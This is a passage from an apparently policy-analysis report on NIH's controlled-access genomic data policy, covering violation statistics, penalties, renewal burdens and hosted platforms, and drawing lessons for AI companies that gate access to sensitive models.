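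Three months later, in a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, NIH (2025) proposed requiring access controls for more kinds of data, including measurements of proteins and images of the face or head. Institutions would have to assess data they had already shared, but would not have to move them to a controlled tier. This concession is practical because people may already hold copies, but it could leave two similar datasets in different tiers only because one was shared earlier.

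The draft does not reverse the 2018 decision. NIH suggested it might list genomic summary results among the data that typically need no controls. It took comments until 18 March 2026 and published them in April.

| Change | Approvals or data from before the change |
|---|---|
| April 2024: no new requests from countries of concern | NIH continued to renew existing approvals |
| January 2025: stricter security standard | Researchers had to meet it at their next renewal |
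| April 2025: bar on institutions in six countries | No exception for existing approvals |
| September 2025 to February 2026: further standards for repositories | Access depends on whether the repository complies |
| December 2025 draft: more data types controlled | Data already shared could stay where they are |

### What NIH found when researchers broke the rules

NIH had approved 42,292 requests by July 2018 and recorded 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Nobody knows what share of violations NIH discovered, but if it was only one in ten, the true rate would still have been below 1%.

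The *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case without naming the researchers. In seven cases, an approved user did research outside the approved project. NIH suspended all seven users, five for three months and two for six. One of them had simply expanded the project before the committee approved the change.

At least ten cases came from mistakes by NIH's own committees, software or data processing. Once, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the researcher downloaded the data. NIH had to ask the researcher to destroy the data and confirm its destruction, whereas OpenAI could switch off access to Daybreak Blue after its own verification error in August 2026.

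NIH imposed 14 fixed-length suspensions in these cases, ranging from one to six months. A researcher who reported their own unapproved research was suspended for three months, the same as several others who had done unapproved research, which gives people little reason to come forward. GAO found that NIH was later more lenient, often imposing no penalty on researchers who reported a violation and quickly corrected it. Of the 40 violations GAO examined from July 2018 to May 2024, only eight had led to penalties, though nine were still under investigation. Ten of the 40 were only failures to cite an NIH database.

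GAO mainly criticised NIH for checking security only when it suspected a problem. For example, NIH did not proactively audit whether approved users encrypted their data. NIH replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. Reviewing a small random sample would take much less work and would help show whether the low violation rate reflects good behaviour or weak detection.

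### The burden of applying and renewing

Researchers mostly complain about the effort of getting access. In a 2017 comment to NIH, Russ Altman of Stanford University called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out. He acknowledged that this was an exaggeration, but wrote that requests had been arduous and had discouraged students and postdoctoral fellows.

The paperwork looks modest by NIH's own figures. In its *Supporting Statement A* (2026), NIH estimates that a first request takes the researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30, while a renewal takes them 15 and 18 minutes. Researchers make about four requests a year on average, so a typical researcher and their signing official would together spend about five hours on the first requests and a little over two hours on renewing them.

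These estimates come from simulations of filling in the forms. They leave out the wait for a committee's decision and the time and money needed to meet the security standard. For many applicants, such as a university that spends months upgrading its computers, these are likely to be larger burdens than a 15-minute form.

NIH argues that less frequent renewal would weaken its oversight and could lead to more violations. The evidence partly supports this, because committees found some of the violations NIH confirmed when they reviewed renewal and close-out forms. A committee can compare a researcher's publications with the approved project and notice work that goes beyond it. Renewal is less useful for catching a researcher who lies on the form and doesn't publish.

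The best answer to both sides is to make renewal quick when nothing has changed. NIH's new application system has a simple renewal for unchanged projects. It also lets outside collaborators join one request, whereas each previously had to submit an identical one. An AI company could likewise ask approved users to confirm their staff, purpose and security each year, and then it would only need to examine the changes.

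As with annual export licences, the company would still need a rule for models released between renewals. If it moved users to new models automatically, it would be relying on checks made for a weaker model up to a year earlier.

### Downloaded data and hosted models

Tying approval to a project is useful for AI too, and OpenAI already limits approved biology laboratories to the activities in their applications. Such limits are easier to enforce with a hosted model than with downloaded data. A laboratory approved to study heart disease could use its copy of a dataset to study something else, and NIH might find out only from a publication. An AI company may notice such a change from the laboratory's requests, if it is allowed to examine them.

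NIH can revoke an approval immediately, but it then depends on the institution to delete the data. NIH has also had to consider whether a generative AI model trained on the data counts as a copy, since such a model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), NIH prohibited users from sharing models trained on its controlled data.

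The NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting health and genetic data from at least a million people, works more like a hosted model because researchers must analyse the data on its own cloud platform instead of downloading them. The platform alerts staff if someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme audits users at random. The programme can end a researcher's access without asking for the data back, although the researcher keeps whatever they have learned.

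Hosting makes such controls possible but does not ensure that they are applied. In *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, the inspector general of HHS, NIH's parent department, found that NIH had not made sure the organisation running the platform limited authorised users' access as the programme's policies required.
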